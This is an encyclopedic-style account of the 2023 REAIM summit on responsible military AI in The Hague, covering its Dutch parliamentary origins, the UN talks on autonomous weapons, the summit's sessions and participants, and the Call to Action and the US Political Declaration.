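# The 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague on military AI: programme, participants and proceedings

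## Why did the Netherlands call a summit on military AI?

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, was the first international summit on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. It was held at the World Forum in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023*, the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, hosted it in close cooperation with the Ministry of Defence. South Korea's foreign minister co-hosted it. Companies, universities, think tanks and campaign groups took part alongside governments. The summit produced a non-binding closing statement, the Call to Action.

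In 2019 Dutch members of parliament asked their government to push for a treaty on new weapons of mass destruction. Their motion did not mention AI, but by 2023 ministers were presenting a two-day conference on AI as their way of carrying out the motion. By then UN talks on autonomous weapons had made little progress, and ministers had come to think that weapons were only part of what AI would change in war.

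### What military AI covers

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Suppose a drone films a road for ten hours. An analyst could watch all the footage, or software could pick out the four minutes in which a lorry stops and unloads, and recommend that someone review them. That software is a decision-support system, which analyses data and advises a commander but does not itself use force. It can still affect who gets attacked, because the commander decides based on what the software picked out and may never see what it missed.

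Hoekstra and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, wrote to parliament on 26 January 2023 that AI would be largely decisive for data analysis, decision support, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Their letter, the Rijksoverheid's *Nederlandse inzet REAIM conferentie over verantwoorde AI in het militaire domein* (2023), also listed cyber defence, space, drone swarms and the command and control of nuclear weapons as subjects for the summit. In October 2022, Ollongren had told a parliamentary committee about uses outside combat, including logistics robots and surgical robots that could treat wounded soldiers. That debate is recorded in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* ("International Security Strategy", 2022) by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, which keeps most of its papers on the summit in a file of the same name.

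A working definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have never agreed on a definition, and the Dutch had a practical reason to care which one was used. Their navy uses the Goalkeeper, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Ollongren classed it as automatic rather than autonomous because the crew choose where to point it, decide whether it may respond by itself, and can stop it, but a looser definition might well include it. The cabinet worried that a ban with too wide a definition could cover the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air-defence system, while one with too narrow a definition would have little effect.

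The word "responsible" in the summit's name came from American policy. Responsible AI means that armed forces should develop and use AI lawfully and reliably, with humans accountable for it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis written the month after the meeting, credits the United States with bringing the concept into the military domain. The US published ethical principles for every military use of AI in February 2020. All thirty countries then in NATO agreed to the alliance's own principles in 2021. No comparable text yet existed for a wider group of states.

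### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States already had a place to discuss one part of the subject, autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that meets a few times a year. The cabinet described the state of these talks in a letter of 17 June 2022 in the Tweede Kamer's *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Defensie* (2022), the file on the defence budget.

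The group's most tangible result was a set of eleven legally non-binding guiding principles. States agreed ten of them in 2018 and in 2019 added the eleventh, which says that people and machines must work together throughout the process of choosing and attacking targets if the use of such weapons is to be lawful. Stef Blok, then foreign minister, welcomed this in a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2019), but was disappointed that states could not agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Several had also rejected concrete goals for clarifying how existing law applied.

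By 2022 the cabinet saw four camps in the debate over autonomous weapons. Some states thought existing law was enough. Others, long including the Netherlands, wanted to clarify that law without committing to a ban. A more ambitious camp wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the most ambitious wanted a new ban covering many autonomous weapons. In that same June letter, the cabinet changed the Dutch position by accepting its advisers' recommendation to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

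The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states were discussing autonomous weapons, works by consensus, so a single state can block a formal decision. Campaigners and some governments wanted to move the negotiations elsewhere, as states had done for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In a Dutch parliamentary committee debate on 5 October 2022, Salima Belhaj of the liberal party D66 argued that years of talks had shown the CCW to be ineffective, and that the Netherlands should start a parallel process with willing countries. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party warned that a country like Russia could veto any rules. Members from two of D66's coalition partners did not want the Netherlands to act ahead of its NATO allies.

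Hoekstra favoured the UN route. He told the Tweede Kamer that a ban made sense only if nearly every country signed it and others could check that they complied. The major military powers were all in the CCW and had little interest in talks elsewhere.

Van Dijk's warning has held up well. Løvold (2026) reports from Geneva, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, that a clear majority at the convention's review conference in November 2026 at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three on the last morning, the text instead had states "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with its legal status left open. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. Hoekstra's objection still applies, though, because a treaty without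 Russia and the United States would not restrict their weapons.

### Why a wider agenda

The Dutch government was committed to the UN talks, but gave their limited scope as its reason for holding a separate meeting. The GGE has a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons, which doesn't cover the drone-footage software described above. Ministers were also worried about whether that kind of system would behave predictably, whether people would keep control of it, and whether it would make violence escalate. Hoekstra told the committee that the subject was getting little attention but could have very large consequences for peace, and that the Netherlands wanted a leading role in it.

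In a letter of 8 July 2022, in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), the ministers wrote that they did not intend to reach decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. They repeated the point in June 2023 in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), writing that REAIM was broader than the expert group's mandate and offered no alternative platform for formal talks or decisions on those weapons.

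Belhaj and Van Dijk were frustrated that an international conference on military AI in their own country did not have the most contentious kind of military AI on its agenda. Hoekstra said he was open to including it but wanted to look at how. He also lowered expectations, saying that anyone listening to the members might think the February conference would half solve the problem, when it would not come even slightly close.

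The question of a ban came up again after the summit, in a written exchange between Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2023) in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*. Hammelburg, also of D66, asked why the ministers had not sought a political commitment to one. They answered that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to raise the subject on the international agenda and contribute to stronger regulation in time, and that there was limited support for negotiating a ban outside the expert group. Their position is coherent, but the organisers could ask little of participants if they wanted nearly everyone to attend.

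### From the Koopmans motion to The Hague

The summit formally originated in a motion of 24 April 2019. Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019), in *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, observed that new technology was producing weapons that were cheaper and easier to make, could kill on an enormous scale, and were not covered by existing non-proliferation treaties. They called on the government to work with like-minded countries for the broadest possible treaty, or other binding rules, on the production, deployment, spread and use of "new potential weapons of mass destruction".

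The cabinet was not keen, and Blok replied in September 2019 that existing international law was sufficient for now, that new technologies were too diverse for one general treaty, and that extra rules might obstruct useful civilian work. A year later, in the Rijksoverheid's *Opvolging motie Koopmans c.s* (2020), Blok repeated this view of the law and announced a meeting of legal experts to look for gaps in it. The experts met that November and mostly agreed with the cabinet, though they thought states might later have to reinterpret the law.

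The motion led to a conference partly because more staff became available. Blok (2021) told parliament in March 2021 that a budget amendment by Koopmans had led the cabinet to free people for extra work on new technology and arms control. The minister now planned an international conference for that year, with an arms-control initiative on one or a few technologies, perhaps drone swarms and robotics.

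The conference was delayed, and its subject changed. By October 2021 a new foreign minister, Ben Knapen, was planning it for the end of 2022 and had chosen AI as the subject, which was widely regarded as one of the most disruptive technologies and had many military uses. In a letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021), Knapen wrote that he wanted countries and others to take a concrete step towards international agreements on military AI, based on existing law. He added that the conference should be a starting point, not an end goal, and that the next cabinet should make the final decision on its purpose.

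The cabinet that included Hoekstra and Ollongren moved the date to early 2023. In their July 2022 letter, the two ministers said the goal was a joint international agenda that as many countries as possible would support. They had begun more detailed talks with a group of 17 countries about possible political outcomes.

Hoekstra announced the summit at the UN General Assembly in New York in September 2022. The minister said that if states did not agree on frameworks for military AI now, "we will regret it later". World Forum The Hague reports that representatives of eleven countries joined Hoekstra for the launch, including the United States, France, Turkey, Indonesia, Chile and South Korea. Hoekstra also appeared in an online talk show at UN headquarters with Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament.

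Accounts differ a little on when the consultations took place. Just Security places a series of regional consultations with states, and exchanges with industry, between the New York announcement and an expert workshop, which would leave about five weeks for all of them. But the ministers wrote in June 2023 that they had been consulting a group of countries from every region for a year and a half, and they had already reported talks in July 2022. The consultations were therefore probably well under way by September 2022 and continued afterwards.

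The workshop took place at a historic naval storehouse in Amsterdam on 31 October and 1 November 2022. Fifty experts in law, ethics, AI, human factors, industry and policy took part, and the Government of the Netherlands published their main conclusions. One was that soldiers who do not understand a system may not trust it enough to use it, while soldiers who misunderstand it may rely on it too much. The experts wanted new ways of measuring trust, and training to go with them. They also wanted more attention to how developers build AI and less reliance on regulating it afterwards.

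The ministers did not mention a co-host in July 2022. In their January 2023 letter, they reported that they had approached South Korea and found it willing to co-host, but they did not say when this happened.

### What the hosts wanted from the meeting

The Government of the Netherlands gave the summit three official aims:

- to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda;
- to get a wide group of participants to contribute to concrete next steps;
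- to increase knowledge by sharing experience, good practice and solutions.

The Netherlands organised the programme around three themes. The first, "Mythbusting AI", dealt with what people need to know about the technology, such as how reliable and predictable it is, whether anyone can explain its results, and how biased data affects them. The second, responsible deployment and use, covered the benefits and weak points of AI in military practice. The third was governance frameworks, where participants were to discuss which rules already apply and what else might help.

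Hoekstra had promised the committee a final update before the summit. Foreign ministry officials gave him a draft letter on 12 January, noting that the summit gave effect to the Koopmans motion (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2023). The letter went out on 26 January, eleven days after the deadline. The cabinet wrote that it wanted to agree on an international closing statement, with responsible development and use of military AI as its starting point and objective. It called the summit a first step in setting an international agenda and hoped to start a dialogue afterwards about the importance of international agreements.

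The cabinet's plan for the summit differed greatly from the motion by Koopmans and colleagues, which had asked for binding rules on weapons. The cabinet was now aiming for a statement that might lead to discussion of rules for military AI, a subject mostly not about weapons. It also wanted the summit to show why armed forces needed AI, and cited the war in Ukraine as a reason to invest in those forces. Agreements were still the eventual goal, but only a generous reading of the motion supports the claim that the summit carried it out.

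The same letter explains why the cabinet wanted companies and universities to attend. Most AI development happens in the civilian sector, so an agreement among defence ministries alone would miss many of the people who make the technology. Blok had already pointed out in 2021 that the civilian origins of new technologies made them easy to obtain and hard for governments to control. Ollongren also told the committee that human control had to be the starting point during research and development, before an army buys a system. At that stage, engineers at a company or university often make the decisions. The government had commercial interests in mind as well. Knapen had written in 2021 that a level playing field for Dutch companies was essential, and Hoekstra and Ollongren wanted to preserve room for research and innovation.

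## Who came, and what happened in the open sessions?

About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries came to the World Forum, and 80 governments sent delegations. These figures, from Hoekstra and Ollongren's June 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer, are the best supported of several in circulation. The delegations held a closed round table on the second day. Most of the rest of the programme was open to anyone who had registered.

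### Counting people, countries and delegations

The Government of the Netherlands announced some 2,000 delegates as the summit ended. Ministers had four months to check that figure before they wrote to parliament, and they repeated it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave the lowest count, some 1,700 participants from more than 80 countries, in SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*. The summit's own Twitter account gave the highest, 2,500 people from 100 countries, in a post the day after the close that Gizmodo reproduced. Perhaps the higher figure includes people who registered but did not attend, but that is a guess.

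The figures of more than 100 countries and 80 delegations can both be right, because the first is the number of countries participants came from and the second is the number of governments that sent a delegation. A researcher whose government sent no delegation still added a country to the first figure. The Twitter post confused matters by referring to "80 government representatives", which would mean one person per government.

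Some journalists gave a much lower number. Capelouto (2023), in *AI and the military*, reported 50 countries on the second morning. That figure probably predates the summit, since AFP's *Killer AI?* (2023) had said on 9 February that around 50 countries would attend. Bloomberg's *Nations Debate AI on the Battlefield* reported officials from more than 60 governments, which is close to the number that endorsed the closing statement. According to Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?*, 60 countries joined the statement and 20 others attended without signing, which again makes 80.

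Experts and "other interested parties" from anywhere in the world could sign up for the summit from 1 December 2022, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022). HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, said that attendance was free but registration was compulsory because of strict security.

### The film and the programme around it

Hoekstra opened the summit with three sentences written by ChatGPT, which had been released less than three months earlier. He then told the audience that the chatbot had written them.

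The organisers commissioned a fictional film to link the plenary sessions. It was about AI that analyses data and surveillance for a military operation, a subject that suited the hosts' wish to discuss more than weapons. Each part introduced a panel of experts, who then discussed the problem it showed. In one scene, an actor concludes that there is a fair chance of data bias, and another replies, "Yes sir, that is correct." The Government of the Netherlands' *Diverse programme international summit on Artificial Intelligence* had promised discussions of reliability, explainability, accountability and the international agreements that apply.

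Remote viewers could watch all the plenary sessions on YouTube, along with several live talk shows and some of the breakout sessions. The breakouts were parallel panels and workshops, mostly run by outside organisations. Sources disagree about how many there were. Just Security counted about 25 panels, the government had announced more than 35 sessions, and the ministers reported more than 45 afterwards. The lowest figure may leave out workshops and presentations. The ministers' count is probably the best, because it is the only official one from after the event.

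The breakout sessions covered drone swarms, space, cyber defence, gender bias and nuclear command, among other subjects. They also covered autonomous weapons, as Belhaj and Van Dijk had wanted, though nobody was there to negotiate rules for these weapons. Just Security reported that the most discussed topic was how people and machines work together. It also reported that speakers had largely moved on from defining principles to asking how engineers and armies could apply them.

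### Algorithmic warfare

More than 300 people attended the session "Realities of Algorithmic Warfare", which began right after the opening plenary. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research group at Utrecht University, organised it with the think tank HCSS and other partners, and divided it into panels on the use, impact and regulation of military AI. Tim Sweijs, HCSS's research director, spoke on one panel and moderated another, as HCSS had announced in *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare session at the RE-AIM Summit The Hague*.

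The panellists disagreed about how much AI was changing war. Frans Osinga, an air commodore and professor of war studies, wanted less hype about the subject but thought that "the train has left the station", since armies and companies were already investing heavily. Sweijs called the effects evolutionary, with AI entering existing equipment at every stage from observing an enemy to acting. HCSS reports that Sweijs expected this to affect strategy as well as tactics. The example given was a deepfake video of Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear launch. Marijn Hoijtink of the University of Antwerp disagreed with Osinga and argued that AI and related technologies were why armies were fighting differently. Hoijtink called this an experimental way of waging war, in which it was unclear who would answer for killing the wrong person.

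Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, contributed a film that raised a more practical objection. It argued that advanced militaries, including Western ones, collect very little data on whom they hit in particular airstrikes, and that nobody can train a machine to attack accurately and proportionately without these records. This is a strong point against the promise of more precise weapons, because a developer can count how often software correctly recognises a lorry in a picture, but somebody has to investigate after a strike to learn whether the people in the lorry were civilians.

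The regulation panel asked for binding rules. Samar Abbas Nawaz of the Peace Research Institute Oslo said that regulators needed precise definitions, starting with "autonomy". Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University asked how anyone could review a decision when nobody could see how a system got from input to output. The organisers also surveyed their audience. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain*, an Opinio Juris article based on the panel, reports that many people preferred voluntary national codes or guides to best practice.

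### Software that advises commanders

The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, ran a session on decision-support systems the same day. Woodcock (2023) recorded the arguments in detail in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*.

Gregor Pavlin of Thales Nederland, the Dutch arm of a defence electronics company, distinguished two uses of such software. It can describe a situation, for instance by finding objects in satellite images, and the people who receive the result then have a chance to catch mistakes. It can also recommend actions, but then fewer people can catch an error before it has consequences. Software that recommends actions is also much harder to build and test, because it needs an accurate model of what each action would cause.

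Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was worried about what the user of AI targeting software would really be deciding. Software can detect the shape of a tank or a person carrying a weapon, but whether an attack is lawful at that moment also depends on how people are behaving and whether civilians are nearby. Davison said the output is only a technical stand-in for a legal judgment, and a user who treats the two as equal merely approves what the software produces. Armies value AI because it speeds up decisions, so Davison asked whether humanitarian law, which protects people in war, in effect limits how fast those decisions can be made.

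Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the institute, doubted that "meaningful human control", the phrase diplomats use when discussing autonomous weapons, was much help here. The phrase implies that a person supervises the machine and judges independently, when the software has already shaped what that person knows. It also implies that control is either present or absent, but someone with five hours to consider a recommendation can question it in ways that someone with one hour cannot, even when both use the same system.

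Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, suggested design remedies. Software could list the advantages and drawbacks of several actions instead of giving only the one it rates highest, which would encourage users to be critical. It should explain its advice briefly enough for a user to read the explanation in time. It could also estimate the danger to troops and the chance of completing a mission, and leave the commander to weigh one against the other.

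The speakers differed over new rules. Pavlin thought regulations would have loopholes and might block development, and preferred a standard way of analysing problems, as in aviation. States must already carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and Klonowska wanted them to extend these reviews to any decision-support system critical to choosing targets. Davison said existing law set limits, and left open whether this software needed more.

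Pavlin's answer to an audience question about testing showed a weakness in the comparison with aviation. Pavlin explained that engineers who fully understand how an aircraft system works can calculate its behaviour in advance. AI relies on statistics, so showing that a system is right 99.9% of the time would mean testing it in almost every possible situation. Certification on the aviation model would therefore be hardest for the software that recommends actions, where Pavlin thought the risks were greatest.

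Another audience member asked whether armies should adjust their ethics if an opponent ignored the rules. Davison said no, and pointed out that every state is party to the Geneva Conventions.

### AI and nuclear weapons

On the second day, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Swiss foreign ministry held a session on AI in nuclear forces, chaired by SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin. The organisers were mainly concerned with nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. They wanted to discuss measures that would make AI reduce nuclear risk rather than add to it.

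Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to a session on the subject, very probably this one. In Zeta Alpha's *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, an interview from the summit, Russell recalled that panellists from nonprofits and peace organisations were clear that nobody should let an AI system decide whether to launch. The United States said the same day that this was also its official position, which Russell called the most surprising news of the two days.

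At the same time, SIPRI ran another session on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law. Its experts considered whether a commander could delegate any of the assessments that the law requires, such as whether a target is lawful.

### Companies on show

Companies presented their work in a "Responsible Innovation Hub". *REAIM 2023*, a preview by the Dutch AI coalition NL AIC, gives a provisional list of the presentations, with two still undecided. Accenture was to analyse mission data, the aerospace laboratory NLR to recognise situations in drone images, and Saab to detect collisions and unusual behaviour at sea. TNO's entry was titled "Predictive Warfare". The ministers confirmed afterwards that companies and research institutes had given demonstrations, but did not name them.

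Industry executives also spoke on the main stage, including Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, and an executive from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Petter Bedoire, Saab's chief technology officer, told a plenary session that governments should give more guidance on accountability because humanitarian law "is not precise enough". He told Bloomberg in an interview that Saab had begun using AI in areas that were not ethically sensitive and taught its engineers where to be careful.

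Bedoire's request was reasonable, but Klonowska had explained why the law is vague. The states that drafted the Geneva Conventions argued about strict rules and chose to leave commanders some discretion so that the law could apply to new circumstances. An engineer still has to set a threshold, and Klonowska's list of unanswered questions included how accurate a targeting system must be and whether a false positive counts as collateral damage. Klonowska said designers will have to answer these questions if nobody else does.

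According to Just Security, some companies engaged with the ethical problems, while others appeared to make and sell their products without much openness or concern. Its example of engagement was the Future Combat Air System, Europe's largest defence project, which includes a new fighter aircraft. Airbus and the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE set up an expert panel to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for it, with members from German ministries, universities, foundations and think tanks. According to Janes (2020), the panel had 17 experts, first met in September 2019 and will last as long as the programme. Starting this early is useful because designers can still make changes. But the panel advises a company that helped to create it, and proposing guard rails gives it much less power than a veto over designs would.

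### Universities and students

Delft University of Technology organised the Academic Forum. In *REAIM 2023*, the university said it wanted to bring academic discussions closer to political ones and to find innovations that could reconcile disagreements. Jeroen van den Hoven led a panel on building values into a system's design requirements, and Filippo Santoni de Sio led one on human control beyond autonomous weapons. Haylat Tibebu of Loughborough University organised a third, on social accountability. The ministers concluded from the forum that developers must test AI in many environments and uses, because responsibility and liability depend on context. A call for papers also led to a collection of articles in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2023.

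Master's students had a "Serious AI Game", which the ministers said drew a lot of attention from policymakers and soldiers. It was almost certainly the board game that de Nooijer and Stolk designed for the two host ministries (*REAIM War Game*). Teams play two rival states, two companies, an aid organisation, a drug cartel, insurgents and cyber criminals, and compete in a megacity, a resource-rich Arctic region and cyberspace. The game needs at least 24 players and four hours (Stolk and de Nooijer 2023, *REAIM*).

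In each of three turns, teams make deals, develop AI and attach it to units such as ships or drone swarms. To carry out an order, a team argues that it should work, rivals argue against it, and a facilitator sets the odds before somebody rolls a ten-sided die. Any roll carries a one-in-twenty chance of a "critical miss", which might be a fatal error in the AI. The game then jumps ahead several years and more advanced AI becomes available. This teaches players to expect accidents, but the results are not evidence about real systems because the facilitators decide what AI can do.

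### The argument over data bias

The sharpest exchange in the plenary sessions was about whether military AI could be free of bias. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Wrap up video REAIM Conference 15-16 february 2023*, General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, says that the most important thing is for AI to be reliable and trustworthy, with no data bias. Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, was on the same panel, as was the Lockheed Martin executive. Capelouto reports that Callamard asked, "Where have you been for the past 70 years?" She said that wars are full of biases and that the industry was creating a technology that could encode them and lead armies to target some groups more than others. She also warned against assuming that only good people would use it.

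Neither Capelouto's article nor the official video includes a reply from Eichelsheim or the executive. The best available answer came from Pavlin, who said in the Asser session that people have biases too, so some bias will always be present. The useful comparison would then be between soldiers with and without the software.

Callamard's argument was still the stronger one. Davison, who also thought that nobody could remove all the bias, gave an example of how it might be encoded. Some forces already target men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for an attack. Software that learned from those attacks would repeat the unlawful practice. If armies keep as few records of their victims as Airwars found, they would also struggle to notice it. Eichelsheim's "no data bias" works as an aim, but requiring it before armies could use AI would rule out every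 system, so they will have to decide how much bias they accept and against whom.

The two sides were closer on human control. Callamard told Bloomberg that industry and, probably, the military accepted that meaningful human control would strengthen an automated system, even if they set different thresholds for it. Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general who advises Fraunhofer FKIE, said on the second day that a human always has to make the decision. Courthouse News reports that he added "there are exceptions". The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun would need such an exception. The official video ends with Vollmer making his point about human decisions.

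### Russell's objection to "responsible AI"

Russell thought the ethical decision that mattered was whether to let autonomous weapons come into existence, but the summit's participants assumed that they would exist and asked how to use them responsibly. He asked Zeta Alpha to imagine a conference on the responsible use of biological weapons, which everyone would find absurd.

Russell still accepted AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and military planning, and thought that AI researchers had some obligation to help the people who defend them. He saw even autonomous submarines as a separate problem, since they are expensive and there are no civilians under water. He feared small drones that find and kill people. A landmine costs about $6, and he expected these drones to reach a similar price, so that terrorist groups could buy them by the million. He thought ethical software would not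 help, because those buyers would not want it.

On a summit panel, Russell asked whether people would use military AI responsibly. If not, he said, governments needed to think about binding international rules. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, told another session that responsible AI should include deciding when not to use AI, especially where lives are at stake. Her proposal would meet part of Russell's objection, but only for armies that choose to be responsible.

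Lauren Sanders of the University of Queensland gave the main argument against relying on a treaty, though not in direct reply to Russell. She argued that the technology moves quickly, treaties are hard to update, and civilian AI is easy to repurpose. For example, a Japanese system for sorting pastries could identify cancer cells within a few years. She thought more export controls would be useful.

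Russell agreed that nobody could stop software from spreading, and proposed controlling the hardware instead. Makers of small drones could be required to check anyone who wanted to buy millions of them, much as chemical manufacturers check their customers under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Designers could also keep the firing circuit physically separate from the onboard computer, so that only a person could fire, over a remote link. These measures answer Sanders reasonably well for cheap drones, but they would do nothing about decision-support software, which took up much more of the summit's time.

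### Who ran the sessions

The ministers told parliament that the breakout sessions had produced an inclusive discussion because outside organisations ran most of them. Just Security was more doubtful, concluding from the nationalities of the session organisers and the most prominent speakers that Western states and their partners were largely driving the subject.

The two best-documented sessions support this. HCSS lists ten panellists for the session on algorithmic warfare, and the Asser Institute's session had four. All fourteen worked for organisations based in western Europe, although that does not show where they came from. *The REAIM Summit*, from Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, describes exceptions elsewhere in the programme. The school ran a panel that compared military AI in different regions and a workshop where policymakers from various countries discussed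 how to govern it. The ministers' claim fairly describes who could attend and ask questions, but European institutions seem to have chosen most of the topics and speakers.

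## What did governments say and agree in the ministerial session?

The 80 government delegations held their closed round table on 16 February. At the end of that day, Hoekstra announced that most of them supported the Call to Action, which was mainly about discussing military AI further and learning more about it. The United States presented its own, more detailed text, the Political Declaration. Hoekstra also announced a Global Commission to study the subject, and South Korea offered to host a second summit.

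### Who was in the room

Hoekstra probably chaired the round table, though none of the published accounts names a chair. He addressed it as host, and a photograph in the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023) shows him there with Ollongren and South Korea's foreign minister, Park Jin. At the second summit, the host country's foreign minister served as chair, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

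The Dutch invited every EU foreign minister, as they told their partners in the Council of the European Union's *Presentation of the first Global Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Just Security reports that many states were represented at ministerial level. The United States and China were represented by lower-ranking officials. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, attended for the United States, and Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, led the Chinese delegation. The Philippines sent Carlos Sorreta, a foreign affairs undersecretary, who sat beside the vice-ministers of defence of Lithuania and Czechia.

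Because the meeting was closed, the public record consists mostly of statements that delegations chose to release. These give each government's position but not the discussion, so they don't show who asked for changes to the text or what the governments that didn't join objected to. Some of the statements may not have been made in the closed meeting. Park's published remarks are from the closing session, while Jenkins and Tan spoke in a "ministerial" or "high-level" segment that reporters could quote the same day.

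Governments had probably settled the wording of the Call to Action beforehand. Hoekstra and Ollongren told the Dutch House of Representatives in June 2023 that the Call resulted from their consultations with other countries before the summit and also reflected talks with companies, academics and civil society.

### Blinding lasers and invisible software

Hoekstra opened with the successful ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed in a 1995 protocol to the CCW before anyone had deployed such weapons. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) told the delegations that they stood "at a similar moment in time", with armies investing heavily in AI and full-scale deployment close.

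He then explained that they could not do the same again because a blinding laser is a weapon with one terrible effect, whereas AI is code that is "neither good nor evil" and might make the world safer. Governing it would therefore have to be very different from traditional arms control. Hoekstra (2023) said in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event* that AI was "much more about risk management". In practice, risk management means accepting that armed forces will use AI and trying to reduce the ways it can go wrong, for example through testing and training.

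That is a sensible way to treat software that sorts drone footage, since no government was going to give it up. But the comparison with lasers fits the campaigners' case better than Hoekstra's, because they wanted to ban particular autonomous weapons before armies deployed them widely, roughly as states did with lasers in 1995. As the UN talks had shown, the hard part was agreeing on which weapons to ban.

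Hoekstra also said that the politicians knew the least about AI of anyone at the conference, and that this made him uncomfortable. He told the other delegations, "We are the laypeople", but added that they were also the dealmakers.

In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, Park (2023) gave two further reasons why AI was harder to control than earlier weapons. It is mostly "invisible software, not visible hardware", so inspectors could not count it as they count missiles. It is also closely tied to ordinary economic life. Countries that do not yet have the technology would naturally have reservations about any control that stopped them from developing their own. Park said South Korea had a particular stake in the matter because of North Korea's nuclear and missile threat.

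Tan made a similar point about access from a different political position. According to the Xinhua report in SHINE, he opposed "man-made barriers" in science and technology and defended every country's right to technological progress. He was probably referring to American export controls, which had cut China off from the most advanced AI chips four months earlier. If so, China and perhaps many poorer countries would have resisted the idea of tighter export controls, which Sanders raised in the open sessions.

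Tan's best-known line was that China opposed seeking "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI". He did not name the United States, but nearly all listeners must have taken him to mean it. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, and mentioned two position papers that China had already submitted there. China still endorsed a statement drawn up outside the UN.

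Sorreta made the clearest call for binding law among the published government statements. He told the round table that the Philippines was part of a group of countries at the UN seeking a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that can attack outside human control. He also warned that an AI arms race "will only leave more behind" and said he wanted AI to serve development as well as defence.

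### What the Call to Action asks for

The Call is four pages long and has 25 numbered paragraphs, but the first sixteen mostly record what its supporters recognise, note or stress. The requests start at paragraph 17. In the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023), the supporters:

- commit themselves to continuing a global dialogue that includes companies, universities and civil society;
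- invite states to build up knowledge through research and training, and to share good practice;
- invite states to write national frameworks, strategies and principles for responsible military AI;
- support more research, especially on how people and machines work together;
- call on companies to promote responsible use and share their practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy.

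Paragraph 6, earlier in the text, comes closest to a rule. In it, the supporters say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". Another paragraph stresses human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". That qualification is realistic and matches Klonowska's point about how much a few extra hours can matter, but it could also be used to excuse oversight in which a person just quickly clicks to approve.

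Paragraph 8 most clearly balances different interests. It warns that armed forces may be at a military disadvantage if they adopt AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if they adopt it without enough testing. A government could cite the paragraph to justify either faster or more cautious adoption.

The Call does not contain the word "weapon" or anything specific about nuclear command, although organisers had given nuclear command its own session that day. The supporters did not set deadlines or agree to report on what they had done.

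### The American declaration

Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed." She said the United States wanted the benefits of military AI, but with safe behavior that complied with the law of war. She then launched the Political Declaration, saying, "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms" (Reuters, 2023).

The Call invites governments to write principles for military AI, while the Declaration supplies twelve guidelines. According to Just Security, these include that states should carry out legal reviews, build in safeguards, make their systems understandable, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons. States that joined would also describe their commitment publicly and encourage others to follow. Like the Call, the Declaration isn't legally binding.

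Most of this came from existing American and NATO documents. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, identifies one significant innovation, the guideline that people should stay in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. This was the news that had surprised Russell, but the United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise together in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

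The two texts do not refer to each other, and Just Security found the relationship between them unclear. Hoekstra presented the American initiative as a response to the Dutch call, and Jenkins said that the summit had inspired it. The American initiative still had no other announced supporters in late October 2023. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 54 endorsing states after the group's first plenary meeting, and the US Department of Defense put the number at almost 60 in October 2024.

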